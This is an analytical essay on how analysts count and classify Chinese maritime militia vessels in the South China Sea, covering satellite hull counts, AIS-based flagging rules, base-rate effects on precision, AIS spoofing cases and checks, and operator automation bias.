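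Mark Valencia, a scholar at a Chinese institute in Haikou, replied under the article that these boats are only "potential" militia. He argued that a boat is militia only while it carries out a task for the state, and he asked why a militia boat would need the advanced refrigeration that the subsidy rules require. Martinson accepts that Backbone boats may catch fish, but says their affiliation makes them available for state tasks. SeaLight's *Fishermen Until Mobilized* describes a similar arrangement in the East China Sea, where fishermen enroll in the militia, keep their civilian jobs and serve when called.

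Asking whether a boat is a militia vessel can mean asking whether its crew is enrolled in the militia or whether the boat is on a militia task that day. Enrollment changes rarely and sometimes leaves a paper trail, so a watchlist can help identify enrolled crews. But a captain about to meet the boat needs to know whether it is on a task.

### Counting hulls at 12 reefs

AMTI's yearly count sets the single boat aside and measures the size of the fleet. The method has five steps:

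1. Choose reefs where militia boats are known to gather. There were 12 in 2025.
2. Obtain satellite images of each reef, about four a month on average.
3. Count every hull between 45 and 65 meters long.
4. Fill in the days between two images by drawing a straight line from one count to the next.
5. Add up the reefs and average over the year.

The result for 2025 was 241 vessels a day, AMTI reports, against 232 in 2024. In 2023 the average had been 195.

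The straight line in step 4 is called linear interpolation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image from June 1 shows 100 boats at a reef and the next one, from June 9, shows 180. The method adds 10 boats a day, which gives an average of 135 for June 1 to 8. The true average would be 170 if all 80 additional boats arrived on June 2, and 100 if they arrived on June 9. Fleets arrive sometimes just after an image and sometimes just before the next one, so such errors should largely cancel over a year, but the figure for any particular day may be far off.

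Boats that move between reefs can also be counted twice. In 2024 dozens of boats moved from Whitsun to Hughes Reef and then, it seems, on to Mischief. If the satellite photographed Hughes before such a group left and Mischief after it arrived, interpolating between images could count the same boats at both reefs for several days.

The length rule does fairly well on the only sample that can be used to test it. A 2019 notice from Taishan, a city in Guangdong, lists 49 Backbone boats, of which 38 were at least 55 meters long, nine were 45 to 47 meters and two were 43.2 meters. The rule's lower limit would miss only the two shortest boats.

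Length cannot separate a militia trawler from an ordinary Chinese trawler of the same size, so the count relies on location and assumes that a big Chinese fishing boat at one of these reefs is there for the state. The Whitsun names support this assumption, and Guangdong's licenses give a rough idea of how far off the count would be if it were wrong. If 70 ordinary boats, the number licensed in 2021, had all been the right length and stayed at the 12 reefs every day of 2025, excluding them would have lowered the militia count from 241 to about 170. That is an extreme case for Guangdong, which supplies most of the Backbone fleet, and it still leaves a large militia.

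### The Chinese objection

China rejects the militia label. When the Philippines publicized the Whitsun gathering in March 2021, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that fishing boats were sheltering from the wind, and China's embassy in Manila said there was no militia "as alleged". Foreign Policy published a rebuttal citing at least seven known militia vessels in the area.

Lu (2026), in *Scripting a false South China Sea drama*, makes the fullest case against the count itself. Lu, an associate professor at Shanghai Ocean University, wrote it for the opinion page of China Daily, a state newspaper. Lu argues that AMTI labels fishermen who anchor at Mischief and Whitsun for rest and shelter as militia, inflates the total by adding a reef, and presents the ordinary fishing calendar as a series of deployments.

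Shelter from storms explains why some boats are there on some days, but not why a fleet arrives after the Lunar New Year and stays until December, as AMTI found in 2024, or why the fleet at Mischief Reef grew from fewer than 15 boats on average to a peak of 200 in about two years. The subsidy that requires boats to spend 280 days a year in the Spratlys, which Lu does not discuss, fits this pattern much better. The shelter argument is stronger for a single boat. Valencia makes the same point about Whitsun, where nobody without first-hand information can prove that a given captain was not waiting out bad weather. The militia count includes any ordinary trawler that is sheltering at Mischief on the day an image is taken.

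Lu is right that the 2025 total includes Johnson Reef (Chigua Jiao in Chinese), which earlier totals did not. AMTI disclosed this and says 2025 was still a record without it. If so, Johnson must have averaged fewer than nine boats a day, because the total rose by only nine, from 232 in 2024 to 241 in 2025. On a like-for-like basis, the fleet therefore grew by less than 4%. AMTI had also added Sabina Shoal, which averaged nine boats a day, in 2024. It reported a 15% increase that year, although the total rose 19%, from 195 to 232. Leaving Sabina out gives about 14%, so AMTI had presumably made a similar correction.

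AMTI publishes no margin of error. With about four images a month for each reef, a rise of a few boats could come from the timing of the images, so the claim of a record is weak. The 2025 total was about the same as in 2024 and well above 2023, and adding a reef to the count cannot account for the increase since 2023.

AMTI calls the seasonal pattern familiar. One would expect the numbers of both fishing boats and militia vessels to rise after the New Year holiday, so the timing of the increase does not help tell them apart.

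### Flagging tracks near Taiwan

The CSIS Futures Lab, a different team at the same think tank, tried to flag individual vessels from their AIS tracks. Its report, *Signals in the Swarm*, starts from the idea that a fishing boat is probably not there to fish if it spends its time in military exercise areas and stays away from good fishing grounds. The evidence comes from the waters around Taiwan, so it does not bear directly on the Spratlys.

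The team first looked for days in 2024 when unusually many Chinese military aircraft entered Taiwan's air defense zone, on the theory that suspicious boats would practice around the same time. It then collected every vessel identifier (MMSI) that appeared in the areas of three Chinese drills, one in August 2022 and two in 2024 (Joint Sword A and B). This produced 11,895 MMSIs for 2024, of which 315 broadcast a Chinese flag and a fishing vessel type.

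Next came the fishing grounds. The team laid a grid of one-kilometer squares over the sea and added up the fishing hours that Global Fishing Watch had estimated for each square. Squares more than two standard deviations above the average became "hotspots". For each of the 315 identifiers, the program measured the time spent in hotspots and the time spent in drill zones away from fishing activity. It flagged an identifier that met either of these tests:

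| Test | Time in drill zones only | Time in hotspots | Identifiers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time | more than 30% | less than 10% | 74 |
| Absolute time | more than 2 hours | less than 5% | 121 |
| Either | | | 128 |

The figures imply that 67 identifiers met both tests and that 54 met only the second, which is easy to meet. For example, a hypothetical boat tracked for 200 hours might spend three in a drill zone, seven in hotspots and 190 in other waters. The program would flag it for spending more than two hours in the drill zone and 3.5% of its time in hotspots, even though the drill zone accounted for only 1.5% of its time. A trawler at 8 knots covers about 30 km in two hours, so passing through a wide zone once could be enough. The studies that CSIS cites for its loitering test use a threshold of three to four hours.

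Few squares meet the strict definition of a hotspot, which makes it easier for a boat to fall below the hotspot limits in both tests and be flagged. If fishing effort followed a bell curve, only about one square in 44 would qualify, and a genuine fishing crew working an average square would be counted as avoiding the fishing grounds. The published rule also does not require a drill to be under way, so a boat that sat in the Joint Sword B area in July counts the same as one that sat there during the exercise on October 14.

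CSIS then searched for vessels that tried to hide. It marked a vessel as anomalous if its AIS was off for longer than average, and it found 87 of these, plus 12 whose time off was more than one standard deviation above the mean. This rule flags some vessels in any fleet unless every boat's AIS is off for exactly the same time, and it flags about half if the times are spread evenly around the mean. It would therefore flag some boats in a fleet made up entirely of fishermen and miss some in a fleet made up entirely of militia. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) argues that useful labels have to come from knowledge of the sea "rather than mere statistical rarity". If boats near Taiwan carry the same weak Class B transponders as those at Whitsun, a long gap may also show only that they were far from a receiver.

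The third sign, a change of name during or around a period of silence, appeared in 209 vessels. They probably came from the pool of 315, which would make them two thirds of the fleet. Either most Chinese fishing boats near Taiwan work for the state, or crews and transponders also change names for other reasons.

CSIS illustrates its method with one suspect that broadcast under 11 MMSIs. All 11 met the absolute-time test and ten met the share-of-time test. The team concluded that they were either one vessel switching identities or a small fleet sharing them, and merged them into a single track. That track was concentrated in the Joint Sword B area, with more than 180 signals on October 15, and is the strongest evidence in the study. It also means that the 128 flags are not a count of ships. If the 11 numbers belong to one boat, the total is at most 118 vessels, and fewer if other boats did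 the same. The suspect changed its name more than 1,300 times in the year, or three to four times a day. Several transmitters using the same numbers under different names could produce this record without any crew retyping a name.

CSIS acknowledges that its thresholds are a first step and that it cannot observe a vessel's intent, yet it concludes that its findings are "unambiguous" and that the vessels are "instruments of political warfare at sea". The method supports a more modest claim, that these 128 identifiers deserve a closer look before the other 187. That is useful to an analyst with limited time, but it is weak support for CSIS's proposal to publish a blacklist.

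The team could have tested the rule without secret information by running it on Taiwanese and Japanese fishing boats in the same waters. Nobody suspects those boats of working for Beijing, so the share flagged would have shown how often the rule mistakes ordinary fishing crews for militia. The 41% it flagged among Chinese boats would be strong evidence of militia activity if it flagged 5% of the other boats, but weak evidence if it flagged 35%.

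### What learned models recognize

Both methods so far use fixed rules, but models that learn from examples can now classify a ship's movements quite well. One of the best documented is Atlantes, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built to track AIS signals worldwide in real time (Herzog, Hansen and colleagues, 2025). Twenty maritime analysts labeled more than 15 million AIS messages by what the vessel was doing. The model learned from these labels to sort behavior into five classes: transiting, anchored, moored, fishing and other. A second model decides whether a signal comes from a vessel or a buoy.

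The second model is right 97.5% of the time. The activity model is right 71% of the time overall, 90% for fishing vessels and 51% for vessels of unknown type. Human analysts agreed with each other on 85% of cases, so the model could not have matched all of them perfectly. Its low accuracy on unknown vessels is worrying for disputed waters, where many boats broadcast meaningless data in their identity fields.

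Atlantes was built to detect illegal fishing and has no militia class. It could still provide useful evidence, for example that a trawler has been anchored at Whitsun for three weeks, for a person or a further rule to interpret. It would struggle with falling-net boats, which can fish without moving, and it cannot detect a boat whose signal no receiver picks up. Skylight, the free monitoring platform from the same institute, added an AI agent called Shippy in 2026 that answers analysts' questions in plain language. According to GeekWire's *Ai2's Skylight project launches Shippy, an AI agent*, Shippy makes no legal judgments and declines defense-related requests.

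Other tools come closer to telling militia vessels from fishing boats but still fall short. *Classifying vessels operating in the South China Sea by origin* (2018), a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, trained models on seven months of AIS data to infer a vessel's home country from its behavior. That would help with a boat that hides its flag, but it would not separate the militia from China's ordinary fishing fleet, since both sail from the same country. Ursa Space, a satellite data company, sells an "automated" militia monitoring service that uses 35 radar satellites and AIS, but neither radar nor AIS shows whom a vessel serves.

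Someone could train a model directly on militia boats, using AMTI's lists as labels, but some of those labels are themselves inferences. For its 2024 update on Hainan, AMTI examined four years of AIS data for more than 1,000 fishing vessels with Hainan names. It labeled a vessel "likely" militia if the vessel had broadcast from at least one known militia site, and militia "with high confidence" if it appeared consistently at several. AMTI identified 105 high-confidence and 47 likely vessels. Three of the likely vessels never appeared in the AIS data, so AMTI inferred them from gaps in a series of hull numbers.

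A model trained on these labels would learn that boats at Mischief Reef are militia, because that is how AMTI chose them. It would also score well on a test labeled by the same rule, but the score would measure agreement with AMTI, so repeating AMTI's mistakes would count as correct. Several of the Hainan boats spent time far from any disputed reef, and AMTI thinks they could have been genuinely fishing there.

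Some researchers avoid labels by building programs that look for anything unusual. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) explains that this approach is appealing because labeled anomalies at sea are rare and often subjective. However, it is hard to tell whether such a program works. *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that the field has no objective way to measure the accuracy of these models and proposes a quality index for that purpose.

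Anomaly detection also has a weakness in the Spratlys, because a detector learns what is normal from the boats around it. Nearly every large vessel at Whitsun Reef sits idle for weeks, so the detector would flag one that is fishing.

### Why precision depends on the waters

Even a classifier with known error rates would vary widely in precision from place to place, because precision depends on the base rate, the share of boats that are militia.

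Suppose a program catches 90% of militia boats and wrongly flags 10% of fishing boats. In a stretch of sea with 50 militia boats and 950 fishing boats, it flags 45 militia boats and 95 fishing boats. Its precision, the share of flagged boats that are militia, is only about 32%, even though it classifies 90% of all boats correctly.

Now move the same program to an anchorage where 950 of 1,000 boats are militia. It flags 855 of them and five fishing boats, and its precision is 99%. In general,

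precision = c × b / (c × b + w × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate, c is the share of militia boats the program catches and w is the share of other boats it wrongly flags.

Two real fleets fall between these extremes. AMTI examined roughly 1,000 Hainan boats and put 152 on its lists, a base rate of about 15%. Guangdong gave 185 of its 255 Spratly licenses to Backbone boats, a base rate of about 73% if every Backbone boat is militia. The table applies the same hypothetical program to each fleet, scaled to 1,000 boats.

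| Waters or fleet | Militia boats per 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Militia among unflagged boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fishing boats | 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| Hainan boats examined by AMTI | 150 | 135 | 85 | 61% | 2% |
| Guangdong boats licensed for the Spratlys | 725 | 653 | 27 | 96% | 23% |
| Mostly militia boats | 950 | 855 | 5 | 99% | 68% |

In the anchorage full of militia boats, an alert is almost always right, but 95 of the 140 boats the program leaves unflagged are also militia. Off a Philippine fishing port, alerts are usually wrong, but the absence of one is good evidence that a boat is harmless.

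A program tuned and tested at Mischief Reef could therefore perform very well there but produce mostly false alarms when a coast guard used it closer to home. The true gap may be larger than the table suggests, because error rates also vary by location. Ordinary boats near home come in more shapes and have more reasons to loiter.

The number of flagged vessels doesn't show how many are militia unless the rule's error rates have been measured. CSIS flagged 128 of 315 identifiers. If its rule had the error rates of the imaginary program, about 121 of the 315 would be militia and about 19 of the flags would be mistakes. But a rule that wrongly flagged 41% of ordinary fishing boats would also produce about 128 flags from a fleet with no militia.

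The base rate falls much further when a program has to predict whether a boat is about to take part in an incident. Small Wars Journal's *Beyond Swarming* (2026), by Joseph Potter, an instructor at West Point, documents 270 reported incidents of harassment, assault and similar behavior by militia boats in the South China Sea from 2012 to 2025, or about 19 a year. AMTI's 241 vessels a day are about 88,000 boat-days a year. If each incident involved 20 boats for a day, a generous guess, incidents took up fewer than one in 200 of those boat-days. On an average day, a program with the same 90% and 10% rates would pick out the one boat taking part in an incident and raise false alarms about 24 others, so its precision would be about 4%. Potter thinks many incidents go unreported, but even ten times as many would leave the precision below 30%.

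## Recognising false ship signals

Any program that classifies vessels by their AIS tracks depends on the broadcasts being roughly true, which the system does not guarantee. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* that the protocol never authenticates the MMSI, so a receiver cannot tell from a message alone which ship sent it. Nothing verifies the fields that crews enter by hand either. The automatically reported position can also be false, even when the crew is honest, because civilian satellite-navigation signals are usually unauthenticated and interference can give a ship a false position that its transponder then broadcasts.

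Analysts often call all of this spoofing, although some of it is accidental and a silent ship sends no false signal. The table separates what an observer might see from its possible causes.

| Problem | What an observer sees | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | A hull with no signal, or a track that stops | No transponder, a weak one, or no receiver in range |
| Changed identity | A name, type or MMSI that changes during a voyage or does not match the hull | An unfinished setup, or a transponder from another boat |
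| False position | A real ship that appears somewhere it is not, often after an impossible jump | Satellite-navigation interference, a garbled message, or two ships using one MMSI |
| Ship that does not exist | A signal with no hull beneath it | A beacon on a fishing net, or a receiver error |

A ship trying to hide may send a false signal rather than none. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026), a global study of satellite-navigation spoofing, notes that insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign, so a tanker under sanctions has a reason to keep transmitting but misreport its position.

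### Cutters under other names

On March 21, 2023, China Coast Guard cutter 5201 was shadowing the Philippine Coast Guard ship *Malapascua* on patrol in the Spratlys when the name in the cutter's AIS broadcast changed from "CCG5201" to "DONGYU1527-8 50%". *Yu* is Mandarin for fish and appears in many Chinese fishing boat names. SeaLight's *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook* treats the change as a clumsy attempt to pass as a fishing boat. Jay Tarriela, a Philippine Coast Guard spokesperson, also reported the change.

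The name, with its "50%", looks like one broadcast by a fishing-net beacon. Crews often attach small AIS beacons to their nets, and many broadcast a boat's name followed by a number and the battery charge. But a beacon drifting on a net could not have kept pace with a cutter, and it would normally have appeared as an additional signal beside the cutter's own. More likely, somebody aboard the cutter copied the name. This is the strongest of the published cases because a Philippine ship was close by when the name changed.

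Four weeks later, on April 18, a Chinese cutter intercepted a supply mission to Second Thomas Shoal while broadcasting as "G", a pleasure craft two meters long and two meters wide. Its MMSI was 412000000, China's country code followed by zeros. According to SeaLight, dozens of other ships around the world were using the same number. The signal was false, since no cutter is two meters long, but like a placeholder call sign, it could have come from an unfinished setup rather than an attempt at disguise.

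### The cutter that was not there

On December 10, 2024, a watchdog group told the Philippine Coast Guard that Chinese cutter 21543 appeared to be near Zambales, on the west coast of Luzon. The coast guard sent the patrol ship *Teresa Magbanua* to check. On the way, it picked up AIS signals from five vessels: the cutter, three Chinese-flagged dredgers and a dredger flagged in Sierra Leone. When it arrived, it found only the three Chinese dredgers.

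The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Accuses Chinese Coast Guard of Using Dredgers for AIS Spoofing* (2024) covers three dredgers suspected of transmitting the identity of a Chinese coast guard cutter. Officers boarded one and found valid licenses, a mixed Chinese and Filipino crew and no irregularities. They could not board the other two. The Philippine coast guard then plotted 60 days of signals under the cutter's identity, which put it in Manila, Zambales, China and South Africa, a route no ship could have sailed in that time.

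Tarriela said it was "possible" that China's coast guard was paying the dredgers to transmit for it. On social media, he wrote that the Chinese coast guard was clearly spoofing to mislead the international community. The evidence supports the more cautious claim. The track shows that at least some broadcasts under 21543's identity were false, and the search makes it very likely that the one off Zambales was, but neither shows who sent it. The Sierra Leone dredger was also missing, so it may have sent the signal, or its own signal may have been false. An unrelated vessel using the cutter's MMSI could explain the South African signal, but would hardly explain a Chinese cutter's signal beside Chinese dredgers. Beijing has repeatedly dismissed Philippine accusations as propaganda.

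### "Russian Warship 532" and the boats of Shishi

The best-documented phantom ship is "Russian Warship 532", a signal that kept appearing and vanishing in the Taiwan Strait, the East China Sea and the Yellow Sea from late August 2025. It sometimes covered long distances faster than any ship could. O'Neil and Shats found no government or major news report of a Russian warship in those places. On September 17 the signal appeared off northern Taiwan, moved in step with the Chinese fishing boat *Min Shi Yu 07792*, and disappeared. Other fishing boats appeared to carry it in other areas through October.

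Several boats transmitting under one identity would be enough to explain the impossible speeds. Tracking software joins all positions under one MMSI into a single track, so when one boat stops transmitting and another starts, the track looks like one ship crossing the sea in minutes.

Around the same time, other boats with *Min Shi Yu* names were broadcasting more than one identity. *Min Shi Yu 06718* also broadcast as *Hai Xun 15012*, a law enforcement ship, throughout August and September as it sailed up and down the strait. Others posed as a tugboat and as a different fishing boat. *Hai Xun* ships normally belong to China's Maritime Safety Administration, a civilian agency that has played little part in pressure on Taiwan. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the Institute for the Study of War therefore judged that a fishing boat was posing as the official ship and not the reverse. This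 judgment is inferred from motive, and a photograph of the hull would be better evidence.

O'Neil and Shats attribute the false signals to China with some confidence but are tentative about the purpose. They suggest that China may be testing Taiwan's responses or making the number of ships look larger. They also infer from the boats' shared name that they belong to one militia unit. But *Min Shi Yu* only means a fishing boat from Shishi, a city in Fujian province, and a shared home port is weak evidence of a shared command.

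Some signals may still have innocent explanations. Powered-on net beacons stacked on deck would move with the boat and look like several vessels, though they are unlikely to carry the name of a law enforcement ship. In *SeaSpoofFinder*, a study of position jumps in AIS data, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) found generic labels such as "FRENCH WARSHIP" and "NATO SHIP" on placeholder MMSIs and discarded them as unusable. A signal called "French Warship 2", which O'Neil and Shats saw near Vietnam and in the East China Sea in August and September 2025, could be the same kind of junk data. "Russian Warship 532" is harder to dismiss because it repeatedly accompanied Chinese fishing boats. That pattern shows which boats probably carried the transmitter, but not who told them to.

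In January 2025, Taiwan's coast guard stopped the cargo ship *Xing Shun 39* on suspicion of cutting a seabed cable. The ship appeared to be using two transponders at once, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Ship Suspected of Cable Sabotage May Have Had Two AIS Devices* (2025).

### A survey ship in two places

The newest Philippine case concerns a ship's reported position. On September 28, 2026, the Philippine Coast Guard said that the Chinese survey ship *Jia Hai Ke 7* was loitering about 38 nautical miles northwest of Itbayat, in the Batanes islands south of Taiwan, and ignoring radio calls. According to gCaptain's *Philippines Accuses Chinese Vessel of Spoofing Location in Northern Waters* (2026), a Reuters story, tracking data had shown the ship moving from the coast of Xiamen in southeast China to a point off Papua New Guinea on the same day, before it appeared near Itbayat.

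Papua New Guinea is more than 2,000 nautical miles from Xiamen, so the Chinese research ship would have had to average more than 80 knots to travel between them in a day. The Papua New Guinea position was therefore false, but the error may not have been deliberate. The Maritime Executive's *Philippine Coast Guard "Chases Off" Unauthorized Chinese Research Operation* reports that AIS data from the company Pole Star Global appears to confirm a voyage from mainland China. If that record contains no detour to Papua New Guinea, the error probably arose in one company's data. The crew of the *Teresa Magbanua* photographed the ship off Batanes, so it was certainly there. The sighting supports Manila's complaint that the ship was loitering, but the charge that it was concealing its whereabouts depends on the false position. Beijing called the Philippine challenge "harassment", according to The Star's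 *Beijing slams ‘harassment’ after Manila challenges research ship near Batanes* (2026).

### Cutters that want to be seen

Chinese cutters also broadcast truthfully when it suits them. In 2019, AMTI found that a cutter at Luconia Shoals, off Malaysia, had transmitted on 258 of the previous 365 days, one at Second Thomas Shoal on 215 and one at Scarborough Shoal on 162. Many cutters elsewhere transmitted only near port. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese coastguard ships ‘deliberately visible in South China Sea to assert sovereignty’* quotes AMTI's conclusion that China "clearly wants regional counterparts to know they are present".

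Around Taiwan's outlying islands, O'Neil and Shats found that cutters often stop transmitting just before they enter the waters off Kinmen. At Pratas they usually stop transmitting on the approach, then start again and circle the island in full view. Stopping transmission does little to hide them at Pratas, since anyone who can see a cutter can recognize it.

Changes in how ships broadcast can distort counts that depend on AIS. In *Occupational Risk?*, an AMTI study, Sato (2026) counted 933 days of Chinese coast guard presence at Scarborough in the first half of 2026, adding up the days for each ship. That is about five cutters a day, up from three in 2025. A cutter that transmitted more often would raise the count without spending any more time at the shoal, and one broadcasting as "G" would probably be left out. Changes in AIS use alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase, but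 the count measures only the presence visible on AIS.

### Checking a suspicious signal

Analysts can begin with implied speed because it needs nothing but the AIS messages. They divide the distance between two reported positions by the time between them. A ship that reports two positions 60 nautical miles apart within 20 minutes would have traveled at

60 ÷ (20/60) = 180 knots

Fast patrol craft sprint at 35 to 45 knots, so Raymaker and colleagues flag speeds only above 60 knots. They also flag a ship that reports a position on land or more than 5 km from where its earlier course and speed would have taken it.

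A single jump in a ship's reported position proves very little. Before the team cleaned its data, 36% of vessels had at least one position more than 5 km off the predicted track, and a program that raised an alarm at every jump would flag them all. The team counted an anomaly only if at least 70% of the positions in a 30-minute window failed a test. Winkel and colleagues discard jumps that run almost exactly north-south or east-west, since a transmission error in one coordinate can cause them. They also discard jumps to or from a coordinate of zero.

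The next step is to look for duplicate identifiers. If one MMSI appears in two distant places at the same moment, at least two transmitters are using it, and the analyst should try to split the positions into two ordinary tracks before concluding that a ship jumped. Raymaker and colleagues treat an MMSI that keeps changing its name, call sign or flag as a number that several ships probably share. An MMSI with stable details and constant errors suggests a broken transponder. Two MMSIs that always move together suggest one hull with two transmitters.

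The analyst should also check the signals of nearby ships. Satellite-navigation interference affects every receiver in an area, so if thirty ships under different flags jump at the same time, the jump is no reason to accuse any one of them. By contrast, the signal of the sanctioned tanker *Hyperion* jumped to false inland positions near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported nothing unusual, which points to the tanker's own equipment or crew. This check is important in East Asia, where Raymaker and colleagues found six zones of recurrent interference at sea, including one with irregular bursts in the Taiwan Strait.

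Attributing the interference is harder. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Under the Radar* says Chinese state hackers broke into the transponders of ships near Shanghai in 2019, making the ships appear to sail in circles. False satellite-navigation signals would produce the same circles without anyone tampering with a transponder. Raymaker and colleagues acknowledge that AIS data alone cannot locate a transmitter or identify who runs it.

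Radio direction finding can locate a transmitter without relying on the content of its message. Radio waves travel about 300 meters in a microsecond, so if a signal reaches station A 100 microseconds before station B, the transmitter is 30 km closer to A. A third station narrows the location to a small area. Even one shore station helps, because its range is short. If it directly receives a signal from a ship that reports itself 300 miles away, the reported position is almost certainly false. A bearing on the signal off Zambales could have shown which vessel was transmitting, but the published Philippine evidence consists of the track and the patrol's search.

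The last check is to look for the ship with radar or a camera. The matching programs described earlier list radar objects that have no signal, and the same comparison can be reversed to list signals that have no object. Satellite radar rarely misses a large steel hull, so if an image taken at the right moment shows empty sea where a cutter's signal places it, the signal is very probably false. For a banca, which radar can easily miss, an empty image is almost no evidence. Analysts can also use an optical image or a patrol boat's sighting to check whether the hull matches the name in the signal, which they cannot do with radar.

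Even the full sequence of checks can miss an identity swap. Irregular Warfare Initiative describes two ships of similar size that meet, exchange identities and later exchange them back, as the *Giessel* and a smaller vessel did in the Gulf of Oman in April 2020. Both tracks remain plausible, both identification numbers remain unique, and there is a ship at each reported position. Only a close look at the ships, or a change in draught that the voyage cannot explain, would reveal the swap.

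### How accurate automatic detection is

Software can run the first checks on ship traffic worldwide. Raymaker and colleagues applied theirs to more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025 and found anomalies on 2,663 of them, in 31 persistent zones. They judged the evidence for spoofing strong in 22 of those zones. To estimate false alarms, they ran the program on 22 of the busiest ports, where nobody had reported spoofing. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of vessels in the median port and no more than 1% in any port.

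No comparable figure exists for misses, because nobody has a list of the ships that actually received false positions. By design, the program ignores shifts of under 5 km, episodes shorter than half an hour and interference that affects a single ship. Most of the South China Sea cases above involve one vessel, so its second stage would exclude them as self-spoofing or faults.

Winkel and colleagues also keep only events in which at least two ships jump from the same area to nearly the same point. Their program still produces false detections around Amsterdam, apparently every day, when a data fault makes several ships appear back at the port they left. They recommend that a person review the output.

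The two studies disagree about how to interpret jumps in ships' reported positions. On December 31, 2024, almost 200 vessels in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump along north-south and east-west lines. Raymaker and colleagues take the regular directions as a sign of spoofing, while the filter in *SeaSpoofFinder* would discard such jumps as possible coordinate errors. Spoofing is the better-supported explanation here because the jumps were simultaneous and US government data show a matching pattern, but a single ship making the same jump would be a poor basis for an accusation.

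Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by the trace that tiny imperfections in its electronics leave in its signal. Changing the identity entered into the transmitter does not remove this trace. Abdul Razak and colleagues recorded AIS signals at the Bosphorus for 13 days, trained a model on known ships and tested it at least ten days later on batches of 50 transmissions. After they reset the alarm threshold using recent traffic from the known ships, the model detected 88.8% of unknown transmitters and raised false alarms on 5.3% of genuine ones. With the original threshold, the false alarm rate was 20.9%, because the recorded fingerprints drift within days.

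As with militia boats, the base rate matters. If one signal in 100 were false, only about one alarm in seven would be correct. The method also needs a prior recording of each genuine ship, which is feasible in a strait with a fixed receiver and regular traffic but difficult around the Spratlys. An unknown fingerprint there would usually come from a boat that had not been recorded before.

### Deceiving image classifiers

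Cameras do not rely on information entered by a crew, but a crew can still deceive them by changing how its vessel looks. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) studied how a port might recognize an attacking drone boat that looks like ordinary traffic. Reifschneider simulated printed hull patterns designed to confuse a ship-recognition model. The patterns hid the vessel in up to 29% of attempts, but in 420 configurations they never made the model label a hostile boat as harmless. A hidden boat still leaves a radar track, so a system that raises an alarm whenever radar detects something the camera does not will catch it.

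Physical disguise is a bigger problem. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have used fishing boats as camouflage, and some attack boats have carried dummies that looked like crew. The camera then detects the boat but gives it the wrong label, and the radar and camera still agree. Reifschneider proposes comparing the label with the boat's movement. The program learns from past traffic how fast each type of vessel normally travels and how quickly it approaches a port, and flags a boat that exceeds either speed for its labelled type.

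The results depend heavily on which limit is used. For simulated boats disguised as recreational craft and heading straight in at 15 to 20 knots, the closing-rate test caught 94 to 95% and the speed test caught 12%. Together, the tests raised false alarms on 4.9% of ordinary vessels and 12.3% of recreational ones. The evaluation ran entirely on a computer and used AIS tracks instead of radar, so performance at a real port could be worse.

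The method would do little to identify the maritime militia. A militia trawler is a fishing boat, so a camera that labels it "fishing" is right. If it were anchored at Whitsun Reef, it would also pass both motion tests. Painted numbers can still mislead, as some boats near Taiwan carry no name and others broadcast a name that differs from the one on the hull.

### False data in the training set

False signals can end up in training data, because several of the systems described earlier learn from AIS. They either use the broadcast ship type to label a radar image or learn normal movement from recorded tracks. An image of cutter 5201 taken after its name changed could be labeled as a fishing boat. An image of the cutter broadcasting as "G" would show a hull many times longer than the two meters given in its label. A phantom ship is worse where a program moves each signal to the nearest bright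 spot in the image, because the label is then attached to another vessel or a wave.

Careless entries do limited damage to training data if they are scattered at random, because correct examples outnumber them, but deliberate ones tend to err in one direction. If state ships sometimes broadcast as fishing boats and fishing boats almost never broadcast as cutters, a model learns to accept cutter-like hulls and movements as fishing. It could then miss the ships that had disguised themselves, even after they stopped doing so. No published case shows signs that anyone was targeting training data, but the false broadcasts would contaminate it anyway.

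A test on data labeled the same way would not expose the fault, as with a model trained on AMTI's lists. Reifschneider points out a related flaw in models that compare a ship's track with its type, because both come from the same AIS message and whoever controls the transponder controls both. Camera images and radar tracks that people have checked against hulls make a safer test.

Cleaning AIS data can remove false signals that should be detected. Some AIS providers remove implausible positions, so Winkel and colleagues chose a feed with as little filtering as possible to avoid losing the anomalies they were looking for. Their own rule against placeholder numbers, however, would drop the cutter that transmitted the identity "G". A developer who wants to classify vessels and also detect false signals therefore needs two copies of the data, one for training with doubtful messages removed and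 one that keeps them.

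## How operators weigh a computer's alert

A program's classification of a vessel goes to a person, usually a watch officer with other duties, who can accept or overrule it. Either choice can be a mistake.

| | The program is right | The program is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer acts on a flag | A militia boat goes on the watchlist | **Error of commission:** the officer treats a fishing crew as militia |
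| Officer accepts that there is no flag | A fishing crew is left alone | **Error of omission:** a militia boat goes unnoticed |
| Officer dismisses a flag | The officer misses a real warning | The officer catches a false alarm |

Errors of commission and omission are both forms of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice, or the absence of an alert, over other available evidence. Operators can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct alerts. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion when people distrust a program's reliable advice, and the cry-wolf effect when earlier false alarms have taught them to ignore alerts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the ideal as the ability "to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act accordingly.

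### Following a wrong diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had a computer aid that displayed a diagnosis with each alarm, and a fourth group worked without one. Everyone could open the system's gauges. The researchers told the students with an aid that it was reliable but not perfect, and that they should verify its diagnoses.

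The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, and its users got nearly all of them right, while students working alone got about 91% right. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of its 42 users followed it. Of the 14 students working alone, 13 diagnosed that fault correctly.

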